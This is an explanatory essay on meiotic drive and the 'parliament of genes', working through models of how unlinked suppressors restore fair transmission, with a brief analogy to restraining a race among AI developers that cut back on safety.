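# Suppression of meiotic drive, the parliament of genes, and who should restrain an AI race

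## Meiotic drive and the idea of a parliament of genes

Meiotic drive is the transmission of one gene variant to more than half of a carrier's offspring, which breaks Mendel's rule that an individual's two variants of a gene are equally likely to be passed on. The favored variant, called a driver, can spread through a population even while it lowers its carriers' survival or fertility. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report cases from plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals. Still, most genes follow Mendel's rule in most of the sexually reproducing species that geneticists have examined.

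In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the many genes harmed by a driver share an interest in stopping it, and he compared them to a parliament that a few self-seeking members cannot overrule. Gene variants that wholly or partly remove a driver's advantage do exist and are called suppressors.

### Chromosomes, meiosis and equal chances

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences some feature of an organism, and the different versions of a gene are called variants, or alleles. Genes lie in a row along chromosomes, which are long, packed molecules of DNA. Animals and most plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, with one from each parent; humans have 23 pairs. An individual therefore has two copies of nearly every gene, which may be the same variant or different ones.

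Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs, sperm and, in fungi, spores. The cell copies its chromosomes once and then divides twice, leaving four cells with a single set of chromosomes each. Each egg or sperm therefore receives one member of each chromosome pair, and normally either member is equally likely to be included. Geneticists call this equal segregation. Srinivasa and Zanders (2020), in *Meiotic drive*, illustrate it with the sex chromosomes. A man has one X and one Y, makes equal numbers of X-bearing and Y-bearing sperm, and so is equally likely to father a daughter or a son.

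Genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently, because which member of one chromosome pair enters a sperm cell does not affect which member of another pair does. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together because they are parts of one molecule. However, the two members of a pair swap stretches of DNA before they separate, so two genes at opposite ends of a long chromosome often end up in different cells, while genes close together almost never do.

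Geneticists measure this with the recombination fraction, r, the share of eggs or sperm in which a swap or a reshuffling of chromosomes has separated two variants that the parent inherited together. It is 1/2 for unlinked genes, which the parent passes on independently, and smaller for linked genes, down to 0 for neighbours that never separate. A variant right next to a driver goes with it to more than half of the offspring, while a variant on another chromosome still reaches half of them.

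### How a harmful variant spreads

Suppose an individual without the driver leaves ten offspring, and a carrier leaves nine because the driver harms it. The carrier's fitness, its expected number of offspring, is then 10% lower. Suppose also that carriers with one copy pass the driver to 80% of their offspring. Biologists usually write this fraction as (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the drive strength, so here δ = 0.6. Under Mendel's rule δ = 0, and when δ = 1 every offspring inherits the driver.

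A healthy individual with one copy of an ordinary variant passes it to five of its ten offspring on average. A carrier of the driver has nine offspring and passes it to 80% of them, or 7.2 on average. While the driver is rare, its copies therefore multiply by 7.2/5, or 1.44, each generation, even though its carriers have fewer offspring than their neighbours.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give the general condition for a driver that harms its carriers equally whether they have one copy or two. If c is the fraction of offspring that a carrier loses, the driver spreads from rarity and takes over the population when c < δ(1 − c). The left side is the offspring the driver loses through its carriers' poorer health, and the right side is the offspring it gains by biased transmission. In the example, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.54,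 so the driver takes over. If carriers lost 40% of their offspring, the driver would fail, because it would reach 80% of six offspring, or 4.8, which is less than the five that an ordinary variant reaches.

Applying their equation generation after generation, from a starting point at which one in a hundred copies of the gene is the driver, gives the following course:

| Generation | Driver's share of all copies of the gene | Average offspring per individual |
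|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.98 |
| 5 | 6% | 9.88 |
| 10 | 33% | 9.45 |
| 15 | 90% | 9.01 |
| 18 | 99% | 9.00 |

By the end, the driver has displaced almost all rival copies, so biased transmission gives it almost no further advantage. The whole population has a tenth fewer offspring than before. No individual is better off than at the start, and the driver's own dynamics would not reverse the loss.

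When the harm falls mainly on individuals with two copies, the driver instead settles at some intermediate frequency. Such individuals are rare while the driver is rare and become common as it spreads, so the losses eventually balance the gains. Their loss of fitness is called the driver cost, s. Presgraves and colleagues count stalling at an intermediate frequency as one possible fate of a driver. Suppression or resistance silences other drivers before they can take over, and still others reach every member of the population and then have no competing version of the gene left to drive against.

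### Eggs, sperm and spores

There are three kinds of drive, and they differ in the point at which the rival variant loses out.

In biased entry into the egg, the driver ends up more often than expected by chance in the one product of a female meiosis, out of four, that becomes an egg. In maize, a driving form of chromosome 10 is passed to about 70% to 83% of the offspring of plants with one copy.

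In sperm-killing drive, a male carrier makes sperm with and without the driver, but those without it fail to develop or swim badly. Male house mice with one copy of a driver called the t-haplotype pass it to 90% to 100% of their offspring.

In fungi, some drivers kill rival spores by making a poison that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays inside the spores carrying the driver. In the fungus *Podospora*, half of the spores in a spore sac die as a result.

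Only biased entry into the egg interferes with the sorting of chromosomes itself. Sperm killers and spore killers act on the products of that sorting, and a spore killer makes no extra copies of itself. Its share rises because spores without it die. All three are still called "meiotic drive" because the variant ends up in more than half of the surviving offspring. The geneticists Sandler and Novitski introduced the term more than thirty years before Lyttle (1991) looked back on it in *The genetics and evolutionary biology of meiotic drive*, and biologists had been describing cases since the 1920s.

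Known drivers are probably a skewed sample. Presgraves and colleagues point out that geneticists first found the ones that are hard to miss, such as drivers that produce broods with far too many daughters, sit beside a gene with a visible effect, or leave dead spores under the microscope. A weak driver on an unremarkable stretch of chromosome escapes notice. So does one that has already spread to every individual or been silenced by a suppressor, unless a cross with another population reveals it. Visible drive could be rare because suppressors usually win, but also because drivers seldom arise or because most of them finish spreading unseen. A count of known drivers is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

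### Leigh's argument

If a variant can take over a population in eighteen generations while harming everyone in it, the near-universal hold of Mendel's rule needs explaining. Leigh gave his answer in the book *Adaptation and Diversity*, to which the post that accompanied *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* traces the image of the parliament. In Scott and West's restatement the argument has four steps:

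1. A driver lowers the fitness of the organism, and with it the success of most of the other genes that the organism carries.
2. Those other genes therefore have a united interest in suppressing the driver.
3. They are far more numerous than the genes that gain, so they are likely to win the conflict.
4. Organisms should consequently be built, by and large, as if for their own survival and reproduction, even though their genes have plenty of room for conflict.

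The numerical example shows which genes would benefit from suppressing the driver. A carrier with one copy of the driver has nine offspring. On average, the driver reaches 7.2 of them and the rival variant of the same gene reaches only 1.8. A variant of any unlinked gene, present in one copy, reaches 4.5, compared with five if the carrier had been healthy. This loss is small, but it is the same for every unlinked gene, and in a species with many chromosomes nearly all genes are unlinked to the driver. A variant immediately beside the driver also reaches 7.2 offspring, so suppression would reduce its transmission.

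Leigh called the few genes that gain from a given distortion a "cabal" and the rest of the genome, which loses, the "commonwealth". Membership depends on the distortion. A gene that belongs to the commonwealth when a driver arises on another chromosome could belong to the cabal when a driver arises close to it on its own chromosome.

The fourth step goes much further than the others. That most genes lose from a driver does not mean that any of them will produce a suppressor, or that the suppressor will spread fast enough to matter. Leigh showed mathematically how natural selection could favour a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter, a selfish gene that spreads by skewing the proportion of sons and daughters. Such a gene is one kind of trait distorter, a selfish gene that spreads by pushing a trait away from what is best for the individual. This one case makes the argument plausible but does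 not settle how generally it holds.

### How biologists received it

Leigh returned to the subject in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* (1977). He treated meiotic drive as an example of a wider conflict between what benefits an individual unit and what benefits its group, since a driving variant spreads through a population while increasing its death rate. He argued that selection within populations can reconcile the two, and gave the evolution of "honest meioses" as an example. His appeal to selection within populations was important because many biologists of the time doubted that selection among whole groups was strong enough to reconcile them. Alexander and Borgia's *Group Selection, Altruism, and the Levels of Organization of Life* (1978) reviewed the same subject, treating the genome as one level of organisation among several and the cooperation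 of its genes as something to be explained.

Richard Dawkins popularised the idea in *The Extended Phenotype*, where he called genes that prosper at the expense of the rest of the genome "outlaws". Reviewing the book, Cosma Shalizi describes the parliament of genes as the effect of selection favouring variants that inhibit the outlaw, among all genes not linked to it. In his view, Dawkins assembled considerable evidence that outlaws exist, but somewhat less that suppression keeps them from dominating natural populations.

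Crow, a population geneticist, stated the argument most firmly as it applies to drive itself. *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact?* (Crow 1991) starts from the Segregation Distorter of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a driver that causes the chromosome opposite it to produce nonfunctional sperm. Many other genes in the fly alter how strongly it drives. According to the mathematical theory Crow summarised, unlinked variants that shift transmission back towards Mendel's rule "always increase in the population", and this removes the drivers. "Always" describes the direction of selection in the models, not its strength, and a new variant under weak selection usually disappears by chance before it becomes common.

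Crow had asked why transmission is fair. By 2019 Scott and West were applying the parliament of genes to a second question, why organisms look well designed when biologists have found so many selfish genes. They started from sex ratios, which theories that assume each individual maximises its own fitness predict very well despite many known distorters. They concluded from their models that the majority interest in the genome generally prevails over "cabals of a few".

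A genome might keep its traits close to the individual's best while tolerating a fair amount of drive, so evidence that organisms are well adapted is weak evidence that suppressors enforce Mendel's rule. Segregation Distorter, a driver in fruit flies, gains by spoiling rival sperm. As Scott and West note, any harm it does to the fly's general health is as bad for the driver as for every other gene. The genes therefore conflict over which of them are passed on, but not over how the fly should be built.

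### Genes do not vote

Genes do not debate, count votes or enforce decisions, though the word "parliament" suggests they do. Critics have objected to the language of interests and coalitions for decades. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, quote the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth: "Genes or genetic elements do not 'want' anything". Dawkins, whom others accused of this error, called such talk shorthand, to be translated back into a statement about which genes become common. Ågren and Patten would keep the shorthand for guessing where selection acts, provided a formal model then confirms the guess.

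A gene has an "interest" in stopping a driver if a variant of that gene that stops the driver would become more common as a result. Each suppressor begins as a mutation in one gene of one individual, and whether it spreads depends on how it affects its own transmission. The other genes in the majority do not help it spread, but the more genes there are at which a suppressing mutation would be favoured, the more likely one is to arise. The next section explains how an unlinked gene gains by stopping a driver.

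An AI race, in which developers or states cut back on safety to get ahead while others bear part of the risk, resembles drive in that a few parties gain from conduct that harms many. If Leigh is right about genomes, the many who lose can effectively restrain the few who gain. That is a reason to ask whether a coalition of affected parties could be trusted to restrain such a race more than a dominant enforcer, meaning one state or body that can impose restraint without the others' consent. However, natural selection favors genes that suppress a driver, and it is far from obvious what would reward a government or firm for doing the equivalent.

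## How an unlinked gene gains by stopping a driver

A gene that suppresses a driver on another chromosome gains a generation later, through the health of the offspring that inherit it. The suppressor reaches half of its carrier's offspring whether or not it stops the driver, and it need not make the carrier healthier or more fertile. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, calculated the size of the suppressor's gain with a model of two genes, one with a driver and the other with a suppressor.

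### A driver that stops partway

The population in Veller's model mates at random, and every individual makes both eggs and sperm. The first gene has two variants, a driver and a variant that doesn't drive. Individuals with one copy of the driver pass it to (1 + δ)/2 of their offspring. Individuals with two copies have a fitness of 1 − s, and everyone else has a fitness of 1.

The driver that took over in eighteen generations in the earlier example harmed even individuals with one copy. This one harms only individuals with two copies and, if δ is smaller than s, stops spreading before it takes over. Let p be the driver's share of all copies of the gene. Biased transmission gives driver copies a reproductive advantage of δ per generation over rival copies. Each driver copy has a chance p of being in an individual with another driver copy, where it loses a fraction s of its descendants, so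 its average loss is ps. The driver therefore spreads when ps is below δ, declines when ps is above δ, and holds steady at p = δ/s.

With δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, a weak driver with a moderate cost, individuals with one copy pass it to 52.5% of their offspring, individuals with two copies have 10% fewer offspring, and the driver settles at p = 0.5. Of 1,000 newborns, 250 then have two driver copies, 500 have one and 250 have none. If each healthy individual contributes one successful egg or sperm, the first group contributes 225, all with the driver, the second contributes 500, of which 262.5 have the driver, and the third contributes 250 without it. That makes 487.5 driver copies out of 975, which is half, so the driver's frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. The population permanently has 2.5% fewer offspring than it would without the driver.

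Several well-studied drivers do most of their harm in individuals with two copies. Veller lists Segregation Distorter in fruit flies, the t-haplotype in mice, the driving chromosome 10 in maize and a driver in monkeyflowers. The model does not cover drivers that take over completely. A suppressor of such a driver has limited time to become common before no rival variant is left to protect.

### The gain from one generation of suppression

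Now suppose that a suppressor arises by mutation on another chromosome. One copy of it is enough to restore equal transmission in carriers of the driver, and it has no other effect. Its advantage is the product of three quantities:

1. Stopping the driver changes something only in carriers with one driver copy, because everyone else has two identical variants to pass on. Under random mating these carriers make up 2p(1 − p) of the population, which is 0.5 in the example.
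2. In such a carrier, the driver would have reached (1 + δ)/2 of the offspring and now reaches 1/2. The suppressor therefore cuts its own co-transmission with the driver, the share of its copies that enter an egg or sperm together with the driver, by δ/2. In the example this share falls from 52.5% to 50%.
3. An offspring that gets the driver from one parent gets a second copy from the other parent with probability p, and then loses a fraction s of its fitness. The expected cost is ps, or 0.05 in the example. An offspring that gets the rival variant from the first parent cannot have two driver copies, so it avoids this cost.

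Multiplying the three gives p²(1 − p)δs, or 0.000625.

Of 10,000 offspring that inherit the suppressor, about 5,000 have a suppressor-carrying parent with one copy of the driver. Without suppression, 2,625 of these 5,000 would have received the driver from that parent, but with suppression only 2,500 do, so 125 avoid it. About half of the 125 receive the driver from their other parent, so without suppression they would have had two copies and a tenth fewer offspring. The gain is equivalent to the total reproduction of a little over six individuals in 10,000.

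Some of the benefit goes to copies of the ordinary variant of the suppressor's gene. Half of a carrier's offspring inherit that variant from the carrier, and they receive the driver just as rarely as their siblings with the suppressor. But while the suppressor is rare, nearly all copies of the ordinary variant are in families where the driver still reaches 52.5%. The average suppressor copy is therefore in a slightly fitter individual than the average copy of the ordinary variant, so selection favors the suppressor.

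### Why the association doubles the gain

The figure of 0.000625 covers only one generation of suppression, but part of the effect lasts longer. Suppression makes copies of the suppressor occur with the driver less often than chance predicts, which geneticists call negative linkage disequilibrium. In the example, the driver would by chance accompany 50% of suppressor copies entering eggs and sperm. One generation of suppression lowers this to 48.75%.

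When an individual that received the suppressor and the rival variant from the same parent passes on the suppressor, that rival variant goes with it only half of the time. The other half of the time, the suppressor goes with the variant from the other parent. Half of the association therefore survives each generation, and suppression adds a full new increment. Measured in increments, the association is 1 after one generation, 1½ after two and 1¾ after three, and it approaches 2. The driver's share among suppressor copies falls to 48.75%, 48.1% and 47.8% over those generations, and eventually to about 47.5%. About 97% of that fall happens within five generations.

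Veller's derivation tracks this association. When the recombination fraction is r, reshuffling destroys a fraction r of the association each generation, and the association levels off at 1/r times the amount that one generation of suppression adds. For an unlinked gene, r = 1/2, so the association levels off at twice that amount. The association lasts longer for linked genes, which is one reason linkage changes a suppressor's prospects.

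The unlinked suppressor's advantage is therefore about 2p²(1 − p)δs, the proportion by which its copies increase each generation while it is rare. The approximation assumes that drive and selection are weak. The whole calculation for the example is as follows:

| Quantity | Formula | δ = 0.05, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of all copies | p = δ/s | 0.5 |
| Carriers with one driver copy | 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
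| Cut in co-transmission with the driver | δ/2 | 0.025 |
| Expected cost that a driver-free offspring avoids | ps | 0.05 |
| Advantage from one generation of suppression | p²(1 − p)δs | 0.000625 |
| Advantage with the accumulated association | 2p²(1 − p)δs | 0.00125 |
| Chance that one new copy becomes established | 4p²(1 − p)δs | 0.0025, or 1 in 400 |

The suppressor's advantage depends on the drive strength δ because, as Veller explains, stopping stronger drive creates a larger association between the suppressor and offspring without the driver. The cost s determines how much the suppressor gains from that association. Drive does no direct harm to an unlinked suppressor's transmission, so the suppressor does not gain by escaping drive.

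### From one copy to many

A new suppressor with an advantage of 0.00125 will probably be lost by chance. It starts as a single copy, and its carrier may die young or happen to pass the other variant to every offspring. The population geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new variant with a small advantage escapes such early loss with a probability of about twice its advantage. For the suppressor that probability is 0.0025, so about 399 of every 400 new copies disappear.

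To check the formula, Veller simulated populations of 10,000 individuals in which both chance and selection determined which copies reached the next generation. Each trial started with one suppressor copy and ended when the suppressor disappeared, the driver disappeared or the suppressor exceeded a frequency of 99%. Veller counted the last two outcomes as successes, and the success rates agreed well with the formula.

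A new variant with no effect would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventually taking over a population of that size. The suppressor's chance of 1 in 400 is fifty times higher.

A suppressor with an advantage of 0.00125 also spreads slowly, needing at least 1,800 generations to go from 1% of the copies of its gene to 10%. Much stronger drivers give suppressors much larger advantages. If δ = 0.5 and the driver kills every individual with two copies, the driver again settles at p = 0.5, but the formula gives an advantage of 0.125. That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula's assumptions hold less well when drive is this strong.

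A suppressor can benefit without stopping drive completely. In nature suppression is often incomplete, and Veller found that a suppressor's chance of establishment falls roughly in proportion to the drive that remains. In the example, a variant that halves the driver's transmission advantage has about a 1 in 800 chance of becoming established.

The result also holds when the harm is not limited to individuals with two driver copies. Veller repeated the calculation for a gene at which individuals with one copy of each variant are fitter than both other types by a margin s. With δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, about 1 in 530 new unlinked suppressors would become established.

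### A gain without a collective decision

This calculation doesn't depend on what other genes do, so the suppressor would have the same advantage even if no other gene ever produced a suppressor.

The benefit to the population does not help the suppressor spread either. In the example, removing the driver would raise average reproduction by 2.5%, twenty times the suppressor's advantage of 0.125%. But every variant of every unlinked gene would share that gain, so it would not make any variant more common relative to the others. The suppressor spreads because its copies are in fitter individuals while the driver is still doing harm.

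When some people work to stop a shared harm, others often benefit without helping. In the model, the ordinary variant of the suppressor's gene also benefits without doing anything, but it still loses ground to the suppressor, so no further mechanism is needed to punish free riders. This holds because the benefits fall first on the suppressor's own copies and because the model's suppressor does not reduce its carriers' fitness. Real suppressors sometimes harm their carriers, and an advantage as small as 0.00125 would not offset much harm.

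The gain also shrinks as the suppressor spreads. Once equal transmission is common, extra transmission no longer offsets the driver's cost, and the driver declines. If the driver fell from half of all copies to a tenth, the suppressor's advantage would fall from 0.00125 to roughly 0.0001. When the driver is gone, the suppressor has no effect, and its frequency changes only by chance.

### Leigh, Eshel and the stability of equal transmission

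Veller starts with a driver and models how easily a suppressor spreads. Earlier theorists focused more on whether Mendel's rule could last at all. They studied modifiers, genes whose variants shift another gene's transmission towards or away from equality. A suppressor is a modifier variant that shifts transmission back towards equality.

Their first results were discouraging. Liberman (1976), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, concluded that equal transmission is never stable against modifiers with a recombination fraction between 0 and 1/2. Intuitively, a linked modifier that favors one variant of a gene tends to be inherited with that variant and so shares its gain. In *The Masterpiece of Nature* (1982), the biologist Graham Bell even considered the possibility that genomes are full of distorting variants, and that transmission looks equal only because the distortions on paired chromosomes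 happen to balance.

Leigh had already found in 1971 that unlinked modifiers behave differently, in keeping with the "honest meioses" of his 1977 paper. In 1985 the theorist Ilan Eshel provided what became the standard proof, using a model in which one gene affects survival and an unlinked modifier controls its transmission. A new variant of the modifier that reduces drive always increases while it is rare, and one that strengthens drive always declines. Equal transmission is therefore stable against unlinked modifiers. Crow's 1991 claim that unlinked modifiers that reduce drive "always increase" rests on theory of this kind.

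For example, suppose a gene has variants A and B. Individuals with one of each have a fitness of 1, and those with two of the same have 0.8. Under equal transmission, A and B each make up half of all copies, half of all newborns have one of each, and average fitness is 0.9. If a modifier makes individuals with one of each pass A to 54% of their offspring, A settles at 70%. More newborns then have two copies of A, and average fitness falls to 0.884.

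A modifier on another chromosome does not gain when A becomes more common, because it is passed on with B as often as with A. But it ends up in offspring that are less fit on average, so a modifier variant that removes the bias does better until transmission is equal again. The example also shows that Eshel's result is broader than Veller's case. Neither A nor B is a harmful gene, but bias toward either one lowers average fitness.

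### Úbeda and Haig's objection

Eshel's model assumed that a modifier has the same effect in males and females. Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, argued that this assumption is unrealistic and that Eshel's conclusion depends on it. They reviewed the known cases of biased transmission outside the sex chromosomes and found none in which the bias was the same in both sexes. This is unsurprising, because eggs and sperm develop very differently. *Testing a candidate meiotic drive locus identified by pool sequencing* treats drive in females and competition between sperm as distinct processes.

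If transmission can differ between the sexes, equal transmission is no longer the best arrangement for the gene with variants A and B. Suppose that A goes into every sperm and no eggs, and B into every egg and no sperm. Every offspring then has one A and one B, and average fitness is 1 instead of 0.9. Úbeda and Haig call this "all-and-none" segregation. Mendel's rule avoids the loss that drive causes, but some fitness is still lost because it always produces some offspring with two identical variants. Ubeda and Haig (2004), in *Sex-specific meiotic drive and selection at an imprinted locus*, had already found in a single-gene model that average fitness can be higher with sex-specific bias than under Mendel's rule.

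The 2005 model adds an unlinked modifier that can bias transmission separately in eggs and sperm. Whether the modifier spreads depends on the fitness of individuals with one A and one B, both those that got A from their father and those that got it from their mother. The two groups can differ in fitness because some genes are active only when they come from a particular parent (genomic imprinting).

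Suppose individuals with A from their father are fitter. A modifier that puts A into more than half of the sperm then gains, even if it has no effect on eggs. Úbeda and Haig searched a grid of fitness values and transmission biases numerically. The modifier could invade a population with equal transmission in all 119,496 combinations where its bias matched the fitness difference, and in none of the 119,496 where its bias went the other way.

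If the two kinds are equally fit, invasion is much harder. In the example with A and B, a modifier that only raises A's share of sperm to 60% gains nothing, because eggs are still half A and half B, so half of the offspring still have one of each. If it also lowers A's share of eggs to 40%, the share of such offspring rises to 52%, but only when a modified sperm meets a modified egg. While the modifier is rare, this is much rarer still, so its advantage is tiny. The changes in eggs and sperm must also be opposite in direction, and nearly equal in size when individuals with one of each variant are only slightly fitter than the others.

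All-and-none segregation, by contrast, is stable in the model against any unlinked modifier that changes the transmission ratio. It also occurs in at least 57 species of flowering plants, in seven genera, which transmit one set of chromosomes through their pollen and the other through their ovules. In some evening primroses (*Oenothera*), every seed inherits one set from each parent. The natural history of these plants does not show that they followed the route in the model, because most of them fertilise themselves. In 1979 the biologist Brian Charlesworth explained this inheritance as a way for inbred plants to keep a beneficial combination of two variants.

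### How far the objection weakens the claim

The objection refutes the claim that unlinked modifiers always favor equal transmission, because Eshel's proof holds only if modifiers affect both sexes equally, and they seldom do. *Why Mendelian segregation* (2006) went further, concluding that the prevalence of Mendel's rule "requires a new paradigm".

That goes further than the model supports. Úbeda and Haig themselves gave several reasons why equal transmission might remain the rule:

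- The favorable case for their modifiers requires a lasting balance between two variants whose effects depend on the parent that supplied them. The simplest form of imprinting cannot maintain such a balance, though they thought more complicated forms might.
- In the ordinary case, selection for the modifiers is weak, and eggs and sperm must change together. They regarded this as possibly a major constraint.
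- Chromosomes that pass only through eggs, or only through sperm, can accumulate variants that help one sexual function and badly damage the other. Populations with such systems may die out more often.
- Biased transmission in males usually destroys sperm, which lowers fertility when the sperm of several males compete. Unlinked genes then gain by keeping male transmission equal.

Their model and Veller's also describe different situations. All-and-none segregation has an advantage when individuals with two different variants are fitter than those with two copies of either one. In Veller's main case, carriers with one driver copy are only as fit as individuals without the driver. Once the driver has gone, everyone has a fitness of 1, and no pattern of transmission could improve on that. The objection doesn't change the 0.00125 in the example, because it concerns sex-specific modifiers, not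 suppressors that restore equal transmission in both sexes.

Unlinked modifiers spread when they end up in fitter offspring. Stopping a harmful driver usually achieves this, and restoring equal transmission is the most direct way to stop one. Most current work still starts by expecting the majority of genes to enforce equal transmission. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* (Edvalson and Larracuente, 2025) describes an arms race in which drivers evolve new ways to cheat and the rest of the genome evolves ways to restore fair transmission. But where unequal transmission produces fitter offspring, the same selection can favor the bias, and something other than the majority's interest must then explain why meiosis is fair.

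## When suppression pays, and how the size of the majority matters

Veller modeled a suppressor that did not reduce its carriers' fitness, and he began his calculation after the suppressing mutation had appeared. Scott and West dropped both simplifications. They calculated how much a suppressor can reduce its carriers' fitness before it stops spreading, and how much longer a distortion lasts when fewer genes would gain by ending it.

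Scott and West model trait distorters, and their main model leaves the trait unnamed. The distorter moves the trait a distance k from the value that is best for the individual. Both the distorter's drive strength, t(k), and the fraction of offspring that its carriers lose, c(k), increase with k, so a distorter that left the trait unchanged would gain nothing. They chose meiotic drive as the source of the gain for simplicity, but distorters in nature can gain in other ways.

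### Which distorters last

Carriers lose the fraction c(k) whether they have one copy of the distorter or two, so by the condition given earlier for such drivers, the distorter takes over the population when c(k) < t(k)(1 − c(k)).

In the illustrative case, t = 0.87k and c = 0.9k^1.5. A distorter with k = 0.2 has a drive strength of 0.174 and reduces its carriers' offspring by 8%. It spreads, because 0.08 is less than 0.174 × 0.92, or 0.16. As k increases, the loss of offspring rises faster than drive strength, so distorters with k above about 0.47 harm their carriers too much to spread.

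The suppressor is a variant of an unlinked gene, and one copy restores the trait completely. It acts only in individuals that have the distorter, and it reduces their number of offspring by a fixed fraction, here 0.15. Scott and West made this reduction independent of k because gene silencing usually acts before the cell has made the distorter's protein, so silencing a stronger distorter should not reduce offspring any further.

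Once every individual has the distorter, those without the suppressor have a fitness of 1 − c(k), and those with it have a fitness of 0.85. While the suppressor is rare, its frequency therefore changes by a factor of 0.85/(1 − c(k)) each generation. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the distorter reduces fitness by more than suppression does, which here means when k is above about 0.30.

| Distortion k | Drive strength t | Cost to carriers c | Distorter spreads? | Suppressor multiplies each generation by | Lasting loss of offspring |
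|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.028 | yes | 0.87 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.174 | 0.080 | yes | 0.92 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.261 | 0.148 | yes | 0.998 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0.348 | 0.228 | yes | 1.10 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.318 | no | – | none |

A distorter with k = 0.2 escapes suppression, because suppressing it would reduce offspring more than the distorter does. One with k = 0.4 reduces its carriers' offspring by about 23%, and a suppressor that reduces offspring by 15% spreads against it. The greatest lasting harm a distorter can do is therefore about equal to the harm done by suppressing it, which in this example is a heavy loss of 15% of all offspring. The conclusion that unsuppressed distorters hardly matter depends on suppression doing little harm.

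This suppressor makes its own carrier healthier, whereas Veller's gained only through its carrier's offspring. It still benefits its carrier after the distorter has taken over and has no rival variant left to drive against, when a suppressor of ordinary drive would no longer have an advantage.

Once the suppressor is common, the distorter loses its transmission advantage while its carriers still lose fitness from the silencing, so it declines and disappears. The suppressor then has nothing to act on, so it no longer lowers fitness and stays at some intermediate frequency. Scott and West also modelled a suppressor that is always active. It spreads to every individual, and the distorter can persist, silenced and harmless. But if suppression still lowers fitness by 0.15, it does so in every member of the population, so suppressing the k = 0.4 distorter recovers only about a third of the 23%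 loss.

Stronger distorters also tend to disappear sooner. A rare suppressor becomes ten times more common in about 24 generations at k = 0.4, but takes about 365 at k = 0.31, just past the threshold. Across the full range of harm and drive strength, Scott and West found that distorters disappear sooner when they do more harm and last longer when their drive is stronger. Harm usually has the larger effect, except in distorters that gain much more transmission for hardly any more harm.

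### Why selection makes distorters strong enough to provoke suppression

A distorter that stayed below the threshold could last indefinitely, but selection acts on distorters too. A weak distorter may mutate into a stronger version, which competes with the original for places in eggs and sperm.

In Scott and West's second set of values, for example, t = k, c = k/2, and suppression reduces fitness by 0.1, so selection favours it once k is above 0.2. Suppose that a distorter with k = 0.1 has taken over the population. If an individual without any distortion would leave ten offspring, everyone now leaves 9.5, and each copy of the distorter reaches 4.75 of them. No suppressor spreads, because an individual that silenced the distorter would leave only nine.

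Now suppose a mutation raises k to 0.3 in one copy. Its carrier leaves only 8.5 offspring, but the stronger version drives against the weaker one and is passed to 60% of them, or 5.1. That is more than 4.75, so the stronger version replaces the weaker one. Every individual then loses 15% of its offspring, and a suppressor that reduces offspring by 10% can spread.

In general, a stronger version of a distorter spreads when it gains more offspring through transmission than it loses through its carriers' poorer health. If mutations are small, k rises until the gain and loss are equal, at what Scott and West call the target strength. With t = k and c = k/2, the target is k = 1, five times the threshold for suppression. A larger mutation may push k above the target. A weaker version cannot invade when the stronger of two versions determines the trait.

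The outcome is less certain than this example suggests. With the first set of values, where suppression reduces fitness by 0.15, the target strength is about k = 0.301, and selection favours suppression only above about 0.303. A distorter evolving by small steps would stop just short of that threshold, and the population would permanently lose almost 15% of its offspring. Scott and West therefore claim that selection on distorters leads to their suppression only when a distorter at the target strength reduces fitness by more than suppression does. If suppression reduces fitness very little, nearly every distorter that does noticeable harm meets this condition.

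To check the argument, they simulated 2,000 individuals over 20,000 generations, letting the distorter and the suppressor evolve to any strength from 0 to 1. Each copy of either gene had a 1 in 100 chance of mutating every generation. On average over 100 runs, distorters and suppressors both grew stronger at first, and then the distorters vanished. Real genes mutate far less often, so the simulation supports the direction of change but doesn't show how fast it would happen.

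They also built three models of particular conflicts:

- A gene on the X chromosome kills Y-bearing sperm, so that its carrier fathers mostly daughters, all of whom inherit the gene.
- An imprinted gene, active only when it comes from the mother, makes its carrier help relatives more than is best for the carrier's other genes. Such a gene can gain if the relatives are closer kin through the mother than through the father.
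- A bacterial gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can pass from cell to cell, makes the cell release costly substances that benefit its neighbours. The plasmid gains because it can spread among those neighbours, while the genes on the main chromosome cannot.

Distorters in all three models either had little effect on the trait or ended up suppressed. Distortion was large only when target strength and the cost of suppression were both high. Scott and West wrote in a post about the work that they started with sex ratios and built the abstract model last, after conflicts in very different organisms had turned out alike. The agreement between the models makes it unlikely that the threshold is an artefact of one mechanism. It is weak evidence of how often real suppressors have a low cost, because Scott and West chose the cost in the models.

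### How long a distortion lasts

We have assumed so far that a suppressor is available whenever selection would favor it. If the right mutation takes a long time to appear, a population can spend much of its history with distorted inheritance. How long the mutation takes to appear depends on how many genes could supply it.

To measure this, Scott and West turned Leigh's cabal and commonwealth into quantities. The cabal is the fraction θ of all genes that gain when the trait moves in a given direction, and the commonwealth is the remaining fraction, 1 − θ. Suppose that the genome has γ genes. In each generation, a given cabal gene has a chance ρ_D of giving rise to a new distorter, and a given commonwealth gene has a chance ρ_S of giving rise to the suppressor that matches it. The long-run average distortion then follows in four steps:

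1. The cabal has θγ genes, so a new distorter appears every 1/(θγρ_D) generations.
2. The commonwealth has (1 − θ)γ genes, so the matching suppressor appears 1/((1 − θ)γρ_S) generations after the distorter.
3. The trait is distorted by k during this wait, and by nothing from then until the next distorter appears.
4. The average is k multiplied by the share of time spent waiting, or kθρ_D/((1 − θ)ρ_S).

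The genome's size, γ, cancels out. A genome twice as large produces both distorters and suppressors twice as fast, so the proportion of time spent distorted stays the same. Doubling all mutation rates has no effect either, for the same reason.

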